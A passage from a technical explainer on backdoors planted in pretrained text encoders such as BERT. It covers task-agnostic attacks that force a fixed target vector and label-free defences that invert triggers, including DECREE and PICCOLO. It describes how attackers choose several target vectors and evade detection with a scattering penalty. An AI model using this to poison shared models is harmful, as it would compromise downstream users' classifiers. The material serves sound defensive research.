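# Label-free inversion of triggers and target vectors in pretrained text encoders

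## Backdoors that fix an encoder's output

A pretrained text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use in place of the words. BERT and RoBERTa are text encoders, and so is the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Most people who use an encoder download it from a public repository such as Hugging Face instead of training it themselves. They then add a small classifier on top and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on their own task, such as spam filtering or sentiment analysis.

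A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a word or phrase known only to the attacker. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder itself, without knowing what the encoder will later be used for, by training it to output a fixed vector whenever the trigger appears. This is a task-agnostic backdoor, and the fixed vector is its target vector. Inversion recovers the trigger or the target vector from the finished model by optimising an input until the model shows backdoor behaviour. Label-free inversion uses only the model's weights and some ordinary sentences, without class labels, a target class or a classifier.

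### Tokens, embeddings and output vectors

Before text reaches the encoder, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens (*BERT*, 2018). The tokenizer splits rare words into several tokens. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a recent defence against task-agnostic backdoors, gives the example of "pulchritude", which becomes four tokens.

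The encoder then looks up a vector for each token in the embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. These vectors pass through a stack of Transformer layers, where the vector at each position takes in information from the other positions. The output is one vector per token, as wide as the embedding rows. Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so one can compute how a small change in an embedding row would change the output. But the lookup can only return one of 30,000 rows, with no tokens in between, which causes much of the difficulty of inverting text models.

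The output vectors that matter most are those at two special tokens, [CLS] and [MASK]. BERT puts [CLS] at the start of every sequence, and classifiers usually take the output vector there as a summary of the whole text. [MASK] comes from pretraining. As *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a sequence at random and replaces 80% of those with [MASK], and the model has to predict the original words. Some users build classifiers on this ability by putting a film review in a template such as "It was a [MASK] movie" and classifying the review by the word the model fills in. An attacker who controls the output vector at [CLS] or [MASK] therefore controls any classifier built on that position.

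### From a label to a vector

The older kind of backdoor binds a trigger to a label. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, illustrates it with a sentiment classifier that labels any sentence containing "tq" as negative. In their survey of the field, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's problem as a sum of two losses:

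$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\ \text{clean}} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\ \text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x\oplus t$ for the sentence $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $y_t$ for the label the attacker wants. The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on clean text, and the second installs the backdoor.

An attacker who publishes a bare encoder cannot write down this objective, because there is no $y_t$. The labels will come into being later, on somebody else's computer. But the attacker does not need them. A user's classifier $g$ sees only the encoder's output, so its prediction is $g(f(x))$. If the encoder returns the same vector $v$ for every sentence that contains the trigger, the prediction is $g(v)$ for all of them, whatever the sentences are about. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*,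 another defence against these attacks, give the objective in a general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_e\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_e\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,v_t\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda_u\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_u\big(f(x;\theta)\big)\big]$$

The effectiveness loss $L_e$ measures how far the output for triggered text lies from the target vector $v_t$. The utility loss $L_u$ measures how far the encoder's behaviour on clean text differs from normal. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these losses. With several triggers, each has its own $v_t$, and $L_e$ covers all of them.

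Three attacks are the standard test cases. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced POR, short for "predefined output representation". *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, the "neuron-level backdoor attack". *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BToP, which targets fill-in-the-blank classifiers. The three attacks define the two losses differently.

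| Attack | Position | Loss on triggered text | Loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | [CLS] | Mean squared error to the target vector | Mean squared error to the outputs of a frozen clean copy |
| NeuBA | [CLS] | Mean squared error to the target vector | Ordinary pretraining loss (predicting masked words) |
| BToP | [MASK] | Euclidean distance to the target vector | Ordinary pretraining loss (predicting masked words) |

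POR also uses its frozen clean copy on triggered text, where the outputs at all positions other than [CLS] have to match the copy's. This confines the damage to the one vector that classifiers read. Shen, Ji and colleagues point out that without a loss on clean text, the [CLS] output for ordinary sentences would also drift to the target vector, which would undermine the attack.

Planting these backdoors takes little data or computing time. Xu and colleagues needed 30,000 plain sentences and a single pass over them. Wei and colleagues poisoned the smaller RoBERTa in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

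Zhao and colleagues measured a trigger word's effect on BERT's outputs with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. In a clean BERT, inserting the trigger hardly changed the output (similarity 0.97 between clean and triggered text), and triggered sentences were about as similar to one another (0.65) as clean sentences were (0.64). In a backdoored BERT, triggered sentences had a similarity of 0.99 to one another and only 0.08 to clean text, so the trigger gave them all nearly the same output, far from the outputs for clean text.

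In POR, the backdoor sits in the Transformer layers, so a defender has to run the model to find it. Looking for odd rows in the embedding table does not reveal the trigger. Shen, Ji and colleagues swapped parts between a backdoored and a clean BERT and fed the hybrids 200 clean and 200 triggered texts. The clean embedding table with the backdoored layers reproduced the backdoored outputs almost exactly (similarity 1.00), while the backdoored table with clean layers behaved like the clean model.

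Reported success rates after fine-tuning depend on how each paper counts success. On BERT and a standard sentiment task, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 100% and 93% for the two labels, with a 0.4-point drop in clean accuracy, but they take the best result for each label. Xu and colleagues report an average of 99.5% over six tasks, but they count an attack as a success if any one of six triggers changes the prediction. When Shen, Ji and colleagues tried the triggers of NeuBA's published BERT one at a time, one trigger succeeded in 98.7% of cases and the other five in fewer than 30%. Their own triggers averaged 78.3%. In their tests, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on training sets of ordinary size but was gone after 512,000 examples. The high figures therefore describe what an attacker with several triggers can do against a typical user, which is the relevant threat, and not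 how reliable any one trigger is.

The same idea is still used and has spread beyond text. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes an attack on speech encoders in which the injection step uses only the model, the trigger and a chosen vector. The trigger lowered performance on every downstream task in the test suite, and speech recognition fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

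### Why attackers plant several vectors

The user's classifier determines which label the attacker's fixed vector receives, and the attacker learns that label only by querying the finished system. A spammer with one trigger, for example, may well find that it produces the label "spam". Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with different random seeds and found that the same trigger led to different labels.

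The remedy is to plant several triggers with well-separated target vectors and pick a suitable one afterwards. Shen, Ji and colleagues argue for including opposite vectors. If the classifier is linear, its scores are $Wv+b$ for a vector $v$ and $-Wv+b$ for $-v$. When the offset $b$ is small, this reverses the ranking of the classes, so with two classes $v$ and $-v$ get different labels.

For tasks with more classes, they tried two schemes that divide the output into equal blocks and fill each block with either $+1$ or $-1$. POR-1 uses eight blocks and nine vectors, starting with all $-1$ and switching one more block to $+1$ in each later vector. POR-2 uses three blocks and all eight combinations of signs. Over ten rounds of poisoning and fine-tuning, POR-2 reached on average 95% of the labels in a four-class news task, against 75% for POR-1. In a nine-class task, POR-2 reached 67.8% and POR-1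 45.6%, rising to 82% and 58% with about twice as many triggers. POR-2 did better with one vector fewer, which supports their guess that the classes divide the output space fairly evenly and that the attacker should spread the target vectors evenly too.

Another, less deliberate reason for using several triggers is to have a backup. If fine-tuning disables five out of six triggers, as it nearly did in the test of NeuBA's published model, the attacker can still use the sixth.

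### The arithmetic of block vectors

Later tests of defences mostly use four blocks, and the distances between such vectors recur in any discussion of thresholds, so they are worth working out. Take an output of 768 numbers and cut it into four blocks of 192. A target vector $v$ is then a pattern of four signs, $(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$, with each sign repeated 192 times. Let $w$ be another such vector, with signs $(b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4)$, and let $d$ be the number of blocks in which the two differ. Blocks that agree contribute $+192$ to the inner product and blocks that differ contribute $-192$, so

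$$v\cdot w \;=\; 192\,(4-2d).$$

This is zero exactly when $d=2$: two vectors of this kind are orthogonal if and only if they differ in half of their blocks. For the mean squared distance, note that a coordinate where the vectors agree contributes nothing and a coordinate where they differ contributes $(1-(-1))^2=4$. Hence

$$\frac{1}{768}\sum_{k=1}^{768}(v_k-w_k)^2 \;=\; \frac{192\,d\cdot 4}{768} \;=\; d.$$

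Any vector of $+1$s and $-1$s has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared distance between two of them is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Orthogonal vectors are therefore at distance 2, whatever the number of blocks, and opposite ones ($d=4$) are at distance 4.

At most four of these vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The inner product above is 192 times the inner product of the two sign patterns, so mutually orthogonal vectors have mutually orthogonal sign patterns. These patterns lie in a four-dimensional space, which contains at most four mutually orthogonal non-zero vectors. The patterns $(+,+,+,+)$, $(+,+,-,-)$, $(+,-,+,-)$ and $(+,-,-,+)$ are mutually orthogonal, so four is attainable.

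Wei and colleagues describe the backdoored models in their experiments as having "six orthogonal" target vectors, built from four equal parts by the POR-2 method. Six such vectors cannot all be orthogonal to each other, and the POR paper does not claim that its vectors are. POR-2 as published has three blocks, so no two of its vectors are orthogonal, since a sum of three terms that are each $+1$ or $-1$ is odd and never zero. Xu and colleagues' description of BToP does fit six vectors with four parts. They take the six patterns with two plus signs and two minus signs and state that each pair is "either orthogonal or opposite". Of the fifteen pairs, twelve are orthogonal and three are opposite.

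Wei and colleagues do not list their six patterns, but at most thirteen of the fifteen pairs among any six can be orthogonal. The sixteen possible patterns split into two families of eight, one with an even number of minus signs and one with an odd number. Patterns from different families differ in one or three blocks, so they are never orthogonal. Patterns from the same family are orthogonal unless they are opposites. Each family consists of four opposite pairs, so any six patterns from one family include at least two of those pairs. Mixing the families gives fewer orthogonal pairs.

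The slip doesn't hurt the attacker, for whom opposite vectors are, if anything, more useful. It does matter when deciding whether two recovered vectors belong to different triggers, because their separation won't always be 2. It can also be 4, and possibly 1 or 3 if the attacker mixed the families.

### Why label-based inversion has nothing to loop over

Trigger inversion is an established technique for classifiers, and it usually tests each class in turn as the suspected target. The defender collects inputs from the other classes and optimises one small change that, when applied to every input, makes the classifier assign them all to the suspected class. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) describes the goal for images as the smallest trigger that uniformly flips a set of samples. For text, the change is an inserted word or phrase. If a short insertion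 sends all the inputs to one class, the model probably has a backdoor and the insertion approximates its trigger. Two scanners for text classifiers work broadly this way, PICCOLO by Liu, Shen and colleagues and DBS by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*.

A bare encoder has no classes, so there are no predictions to flip and no labels for the loop to try. Trying every target vector instead is infeasible, because the target could be any point in a 768-dimensional space. Even if a defender assumed that every coordinate was $+1$ or $-1$, there would be $2^{768}$ candidates, a number with 232 digits. A defender who knew about the four-block construction would have only sixteen candidates and could run the loop with vectors in place of labels. But an attacker can use other vectors, and a scan that relied on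 the blocks would miss the backdoor in any encoder whose attacker had drawn the vectors at random.

### What the defender has

Published work largely makes the same assumptions about the defender. Zhao and colleagues assume the defender has full access to the weights and architecture and a small set of clean text, but has none of the attacker's poisoned data and does not know the triggers, the target vectors, or even whether there is a backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), on CLIP and similar models, likewise assumes full access to the parameters and no knowledge of the pretraining data or the downstream tasks. The clean text is easy to obtain. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia text, which need no labels.

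A defender with access to the weights can insert anything into a sentence (even vectors that match no row of the embedding table), read the output at every position, and compute gradients back to the input. The defender can also scan the encoder as downloaded, before fine-tuning can blur the target vectors.

A defender cannot tell from the weights which output a backdoor controls. The three standard attacks use [CLS] or [MASK], but Shen, Ji and colleagues also planted working backdoors in two other places. One was the average over all output vectors, which some classifiers use instead of [CLS]. The other was the outputs of all tokens at once, which they targeted to defeat systems that pick out names in a text. Finding no backdoor at [CLS] is no evidence that [MASK] is clean, so a defender who does not know the eventual task has to scan each output that a user might build on.

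## Choosing an objective when there are no labels

An inversion search needs a quantity to minimise. For each suspected label $y$ of a text classifier, Shen and colleagues, who developed DBS, look for the trigger $t$ with the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(g(f(x\oplus t)),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the classifier on top of it and $L$ the usual classification loss, averaged over clean sentences $x$. They expect a far smaller loss at the attacker's label than at any other. So the label gives all the sentences a common destination, and the other labels show what an unremarkable loss looks like. Someone who scans a bare encoder has neither and must find substitutes.

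### Training a proxy classifier

One way out is to create labels. Shen and colleagues suggest this in a sentence on poisoned pretrained models: users can train a classifier on such a model and then run DBS on it. This is a proxy classifier, since its only purpose is the scan. The objective becomes

$$P(t)=\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(g(f(x\oplus t)),\,y\big).$$

Existing scanners then run unchanged, and a low value means that one insertion sends every sentence to the same class. But the defender now needs a labelled dataset. The result also depends on where $g$ maps each target vector, which varies with the dataset and the random seed.

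A proxy can miss the backdoor even though every target vector receives some label. Training on clean text puts the class boundaries between clean outputs and leaves the rest of the output space more or less to chance. A target vector far from all clean outputs can therefore end up close to a boundary, where even the true trigger gives an unimpressive loss. Anything that crosses the boundary also lowers the loss, and in a film-review classifier the word "awful" may do that without any backdoor. Target vectors can also share a class. In the nine-class test by Ji and colleagues, who devised POR, the nine POR-1 triggers reached only about four labels on average, so a scan that keeps only the best trigger for each class would find at most about four of them.

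Experiments on image encoders show how much the choice of task matters. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues took an encoder whose backdoor makes any picture with the trigger resemble a particular photograph of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on this encoder and ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on each.

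| Task of the proxy classifier | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged the backdoor only on the task that the attacker's target came from. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, found the same pattern with a different attack, aimed at the class "airplane" in the encoder's own training set. A proxy for that set narrowly crossed both thresholds (2.05 and 0.89), while proxies for the other two tasks stayed well below them. With another attack, both scanners missed the backdoor on all three tasks. The problem is probably worse in text, because a block vector of $+1$s and $-1$s is not the normal output for any kind of sentence, so no dataset contains the attacker's target.

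Zheng and colleagues' own method uses clusters instead of classes. It groups the encoder's outputs for unlabelled images, searches for the smallest change that moves images from the other clusters into each cluster, and flags the encoder as backdoored if one cluster needs an unusually small change. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it classified 82.2% of encoders correctly. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the target lies inside a cluster of normal outputs. That assumption is reasonable when the target is "airplane", but it fails for the backdoored BERT that Zhao and colleagues measured, where triggered outputs were almost orthogonal to clean ones.

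### Displacement and concentration

The other objectives work on the output vectors directly. Let $d(u,v)$ be the mean squared difference between the coordinates of two vectors. The displacement of a candidate trigger is the average distance by which it moves an output from its clean value,

$$D(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f(x)\big),$$

and its spread is the average distance between the outputs for two different sentences that both contain it,

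$$S(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\neq x'}\, d\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f(x'\oplus t)\big).$$

A displacement term rewards a large $D$, and a concentration term rewards a small $S$. Neither requires any knowledge of the target vector.

Of the two objectives, displacement takes less compute, because the defender can compute the clean outputs once and treat each sentence separately. It also gives a strong signal. Wei and colleagues inserted triggers and 200 other random words into one sentence and found the triggered outputs far from all the others. But a large displacement only shows that the output has changed, not that it becomes the same output for every sentence, as this kind of backdoor requires.

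Suppose an encoder with two output coordinates maps two clean sentences to $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The distance between these outputs is $(2^2+2^2)/2=4$. Candidate A sends both sentences to $(1,1)$. Each output changes by 2 in one coordinate, so the displacement is $(0+4)/2=2$, and the spread falls from 4 to 0. Candidate B swaps the two outputs.

| Candidate | Outputs | Displacement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
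| No insertion | $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ | 0 | 4 |
| A | $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| B | $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | 4 | 4 |

A search that maximises displacement alone chooses B. But the output still depends entirely on the sentence, so B is not a backdoor that fixes the output. A classifier on top of this encoder would swap the two labels, and an attacker could not use B to force either one. Wei and colleagues found the same problem in real encoders, including clean ones, where some inserted vectors moved the outputs a long way without bringing them together. LMSanitator therefore adds a concentration term, computed with an entropy formula.

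A proxy classifier also handles this example poorly. The natural classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives the two clean sentences scores of 2 and $-2$. At $(1,1)$ the score is 0, which is on the decision boundary, so the classifier assigns each label a probability of $1/2$. With the usual logistic loss, A therefore has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for either label, even though it completely controls the encoder's output.

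Concentration alone selects A here, and it generally matches the definition of the backdoor more closely. It is misleading when the clean outputs are already close together. Suppose the clean outputs are $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, at a distance of 0.02. Training rarely makes the outputs match a target vector exactly, so suppose the real trigger moves them to $(-1,1.1)$ and $(-1,0.9)$, while a harmless word moves both to $(1,0)$.

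| Insertion | Displacement | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 |
| Harmless word | 0.005 | 0 |
| Real trigger | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Minimising the spread now selects the harmless word, which has almost no effect, and ranks the real trigger no better than leaving the sentences unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the encoder. Feng and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.24 between different clean images in a backdoored image encoder, and 0.99 once the images carried the trigger. In the backdoored BERT of Zhao and colleagues, clean sentences already had a similarity of 0.69, so the trigger could raise it by only about 0.3. The similarity gap that concentration relies on to distinguish a trigger is therefore smaller in text, and a probe corpus of similar sentences would reduce it further.

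### Comparing the suspect with a clean relative

Some insertions disturb any encoder. A long run of nonsense may drown out the sentence around it and produce both displacement and concentration without a backdoor. If the defender has a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, the same insertion should disturb that model as well, so one can look for insertions on which the two models disagree:

$$R(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f_{\text{ref}}(x\oplus t)\big).$$

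The search maximises $R$. *Assimilation Matters* includes such a term in AMDET, its scanner for CLIP-type encoders, with OpenAI's official CLIP or an earlier version of the same model family as the reference. LMSanitator also runs a second network, but it uses a copy of the suspect encoder and gives it the sentence without the insertion, so the comparison measures the displacement caused by the insertion.

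The reference must be closely related to the encoder being tested, because two encoders trained from different random initializations have unrelated output coordinates, and $R$ would be large for every sentence. It must also be clean. If it carries the same backdoor, both models produce similar outputs on the trigger, and the term steers the search away from it. Even with a good reference, the outputs can differ for benign reasons. For example, an encoder fine-tuned on medical reports will encode medical words differently from the model it started from.

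A poisoned encoder may also differ from its ancestor on clean text. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) measures how well generated images match their prompts when the generator's text encoder is poisoned. Poisoning the encoder's weights worsened the match for trigger-free prompts on subjects related to the attack, compared with control prompts. An attack that changed only one token's embedding had a much weaker effect on such prompts. A defender can correct for general drift by subtracting the average disagreement on clean sentences, $\mathbb{E}_x\, d(f(x),f_{\text{ref}}(x))$, from $R(t)$. This correction should be small for POR, whose training keeps clean outputs close to those of a frozen copy, and may be larger for NeuBA and BToP.

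### Combining the terms

Since each term has its own blind spot, most methods combine several. In general form the search minimises

$$J(t)=w_P\,P(t)+w_S\,S(t)-w_D\,D(t)-w_R\,R(t),$$

with non-negative weights. Setting $w_P=0$ makes the objective label-free.

Adding up the terms still requires choosing their relative weights. Take $w_S=1$, leave out $P$ and $R$, and write $w$ for the weight on displacement. In the first example A scores $-2w$ and B scores $4-4w$, so the search prefers A only if $w$ is below 2. With a larger weight, B's extra displacement outweighs its failure to concentrate the outputs. In the second example the real trigger scores $0.02-2.5w$ and the harmless word $-0.005w$, so the search prefers the trigger only if $w$ is above about 0.008. Any $w$ between about 0.008 and 2 therefore works for both examples. That range is wide, but it depends on how far apart the clean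 outputs are and how far away the target vector is, and the defender doesn't know the distance to the target. A threshold on the total score is also unreliable, because a large enough value of one term can hide a bad value of another. It is safer to check displacement and spread separately after the search.

*Assimilation Matters* tests a weighted sum of three terms on CLIP by removing one term at a time. Two of the terms correspond to $D$ and $R$, but the concentration term compares the tokens within a sentence instead of comparing different sentences.

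| Objective | Backdoored models found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 97.3% | 75.7% |
| Without displacement | 100% | 55.8% |
| Without concentration | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| Without the reference model | 0% | – |

Displacement mainly prevented false alarms, while concentration was needed to find half of the backdoors. The zero in the last row is surprising because the final check does not use the reference model. It tests for concentration and displacement, which were both still in the objective, and for the shape of the loss around the solution. The reference model probably helps by guiding the optimiser towards the backdoor and away from other inputs that score well. This evidence comes from one type of encoder, so it does not show that a text scan always needs a reference model.

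Zhao and colleagues avoid fixed weights. They search for several triggers at once, eight by default, and start from a ratio: the spread within each trigger's outputs, divided by the displacement and by the distance between the outputs of different triggers. A ratio can go wrong too. In the second example the harmless word has a spread of exactly zero, so its ratio is zero however little it moves the outputs. The loss that they actually minimise is a contrastive one. They scale every output to length 1 and, for an output $z_i$ and another output $z_p$ with the same trigger, compute

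$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the other outputs, including clean ones, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near outputs from far ones. The loss is small only if $z_i$ is much closer to outputs with the same trigger than to clean outputs and outputs with other triggers. The harmless word does not produce a small loss, because its outputs are as close to the clean ones as to each other. The drawback of this loss is that the search has to handle many candidates and their outputs together.

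### DECREE

Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper also introduced DECREE, the first backdoor detector for pretrained encoders that needed neither a classifier nor labels. It works on image encoders. It can rely on concentration alone because it measures how large a trigger has to be to reach a given concentration.

DECREE represents a trigger by a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

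$$x'_{ij}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij}+m_{ij}\,p_{ij},$$

so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. (The paper's own formula exchanges $m$ and $1-m$, but its objective only makes sense in this form.) The search then solves

$$\min_{m,p}\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{a=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_a),f(x'_b)\big)>0.99,$$

where $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values and $N$ the number of images in a batch. In words, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the encoder's outputs for different images almost parallel.

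A solution always exists, even for a clean encoder, because a mask of all 1s turns every image into the same picture, and identical pictures have identical outputs. A backdoored encoder should need a much smaller patch. An empty mask is not a solution because different clean images have very different outputs, so DECREE does not need a displacement term. If an encoder's clean outputs already had an average similarity above 0.99, the smallest mask would be empty, and DECREE would report a backdoor whether or not there was one.

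To compare encoders with different image sizes, DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest possible sum of an input image's values, and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the divisor is 3,072, three values for each of the 1,024 pixels, while the paper defines the mask with one value per pixel. If the sum follows that definition, 0.1 corresponds to about 307 pixels, or 30% of the picture rather than 10%. Consistent with this, a trigger of 10 by 10 pixels, which covers 9.8% of the image, gave a result of only 0.037. The recovered mask had a sum of 114, close to the trigger's 100 pixels, so the divisor probably explains most of the difference between 0.037 and 0.098, although Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger.

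DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones, using the same threshold throughout. All three misses came from attacks whose target was a set of captions containing the word "one". Such a target consists of several nearby vectors rather than a single vector, which makes the triggered outputs less concentrated. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas training a proxy classifier took more than an hour and scanning it took another 2 to 10 minutes. DECREE also needed few images. Reducing the number from 1,000 to 50 changed the statistic only from 0.037 to 0.034, and images from a different dataset also worked.

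These backdoors had small, patch-like triggers, and nearly all of them worked almost every time. DECREE missed CTRL, an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole image, because no small mask can reproduce that trigger. DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor, where the attacker adds poisoned images to the training data but does not otherwise control the training. Feng and colleagues reply that this attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in their tests. Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on such data-poisoning attacks.

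An attacker who knows about DECREE can also add a training penalty that scatters the triggered outputs. With a moderate penalty, the attack still succeeded in 93.6% of cases, and the statistic rose to 0.084, which is low enough for DECREE to detect. Doubling the penalty raised the statistic to 0.14, enough to escape detection, but lowered the success rate to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that evading detection makes the attack less effective. That is true, but many attackers would be satisfied with an undetected trigger that works about 70% of the time.

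### Why text has no pixel mask

DECREE does not handle text triggers, and the difficulty of optimising over words is only part of the reason. Replacing 5% of a pixel still gives a valid input image, whereas a token is either in the sentence or not. One could similarly blend the embeddings of two tokens, but the blend usually matches no row of the embedding table, so an attacker could not type it. A small mask value therefore would not show how small a real trigger can be.

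The size statistic is also less useful for text than for images. The natural size of a text trigger is its number of tokens, which is a whole number and often 1. Size cannot separate the trigger "cf" from a harmless word of the same length, whereas image masks can differ by a fraction of a pixel. Allowing longer insertions does not restore a fine scale, because a text encoder has a maximum input length and a long enough insertion would dominate any sentence.

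Label-free methods for text therefore reverse DECREE's approach by fixing the length of the insertion and measuring how strongly the outputs respond. Because the length is fixed, it can't indicate how hard the encoder was to control. These methods therefore need displacement, or a reference model, to tell whether a backdoor made the outputs similar or they were already similar before the insertion.

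## Making token search differentiable: PICCOLO and DBS

An objective can only rank candidate triggers, so a defender also needs a way to find good ones. A computer can score each of BERT's 30,522 tokens as a one-token trigger, but there are about 28 trillion three-token triggers. Gradients could guide the search, but in an ordinary text model they stop at the embedding table and never reach the tokens. PICCOLO and DBS, published in 2022 by overlapping teams at Purdue and Rutgers, replace the table lookup with arithmetic that gradients can pass through. Both scan a classifier one suspected label at a time, and both assume that the defender has the complete classifier and about 20 clean sentences per class.

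### Where gradients stop

The lookup picks a row of the table by the token's number. That number can't be changed by a small amount, and token 2,127 need not resemble token 2,126. The simplest workaround is to skip the lookup. The defender inserts a free embedding, adjusts it until the classifier gives the wanted label, and then looks for the closest real word. Liu and colleagues tried this on a sentiment classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". The optimised vector flipped all 20 of their sentences, but the closest word, "lankan", succeeded only 25% of the time. The vocabulary occupies a tiny part of a 768-dimensional space, and training uses only vectors from that part. Elsewhere the network's behaviour is more or less arbitrary, so an unconstrained search will find vectors that flip the label for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

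A second approach rewrites the lookup as a matrix product. If $t$ is a row of 30,522 numbers with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, and $M$ is the embedding table, then $tM$ is the row that the lookup would return. The search can then relax the choice of token by letting the entries of $t$ be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and gradients reach all of them. GBDA, a 2021 method for generating misleading inputs to text classifiers, uses such a relaxation and adds random noise to the token scores so that the optimiser keeps working with nearly discrete choices.

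Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA to look for one insertion that flips the label of many sentences, and ran it on the same classifier. The tokenizer splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". With three positions to fill, GBDA gave the highest weights to "im", "van" and "duty" in every position. No combination of its top tokens succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the real trigger. GBDA adjusts each position independently, so it can't account for the fact that "men" and "sity" belong after "im".

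### PICCOLO's word vectors

PICCOLO searches over whole words instead. It uses a list of about 7,000 common words and describes an unknown word by a vector $x$ with one entry per listed word, each entry being the probability that the unknown word is that one. Two fixed matrices turn this vector into embeddings:

$$e \;=\; x\,M_{\text{word}\to\text{token}}\,M_{\text{token}\to\text{embedding}}.$$

The first matrix records which tokens make up each word. The longest words on the list have seven tokens, so every word gets seven positions. PICCOLO fills the unused ones with the padding token, on the assumption that this token has no effect on the model. For a known word, $x$ has a single 1, and the product gives the same embeddings as the tokenizer and lookup, plus padding. When the word is unknown, each of the seven positions holds a weighted average of token embeddings.

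For example, suppose the list contained only "immensity" and one other word, with tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $x$ gives "immensity" a probability of 0.7, the three positions hold 70% "im" and 30% $a$, then 70% "men" and 30% $b$, then 70% "sity" and 30% $c$. Raising that probability increases the weights of all three "immensity" tokens together, and no value of $x$ produces "im" followed by pure $b$. This constraint was enough for PICCOLO to recover the trigger on the real classifier.

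The optimiser works on unrestricted numbers $z$ and keeps each entry between 0 and 1 by setting $x=(\tanh z+1)/2$. The entries of a probability vector must also add up to 1. GBDA enforces this at every step, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Liu and colleagues found that this hinders the real trigger words, so they rescale the entries only every 30 steps in a run of 100. Between rescalings, several words can gain weight together. Rescaling still stops the sum from drifting for long, because an oversized embedding would again push the network into behaviour that no text produces. In a classifier with a six-word trigger, the trigger word "immune" stood out with delayed rescaling but not when they rescaled at every step.

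For a suspected label $\ell$, PICCOLO minimises four terms:

$$L(y,\ell)\;-\;0.2\,r\cdot I_\ell\;+\;w\sum_i x_i\;+\;0.5\,L(y',\ell_0).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the classifier's output $y$ favours $\ell$. In the second, $r$ is the encoder's output at [CLS], and $I_\ell$ measures how much each of its coordinates matters for the label. (The published formula adds this term, but according to the accompanying explanation its value should be large, so it should have a minus sign.) The third term discourages spreading the weight over many words. Its factor $w$ is 0.1 when more than two entries exceed 0.5 and zero otherwise. The last term requires a second, clean classifier for the same task. It rewards insertions that leave that classifier's output $y'$ at the original label $\ell_0$, which rules out words like "awful" that would change the label in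 any sentiment model. A defender without a clean classifier can omit this term.

### Recognising a trigger from one of its words

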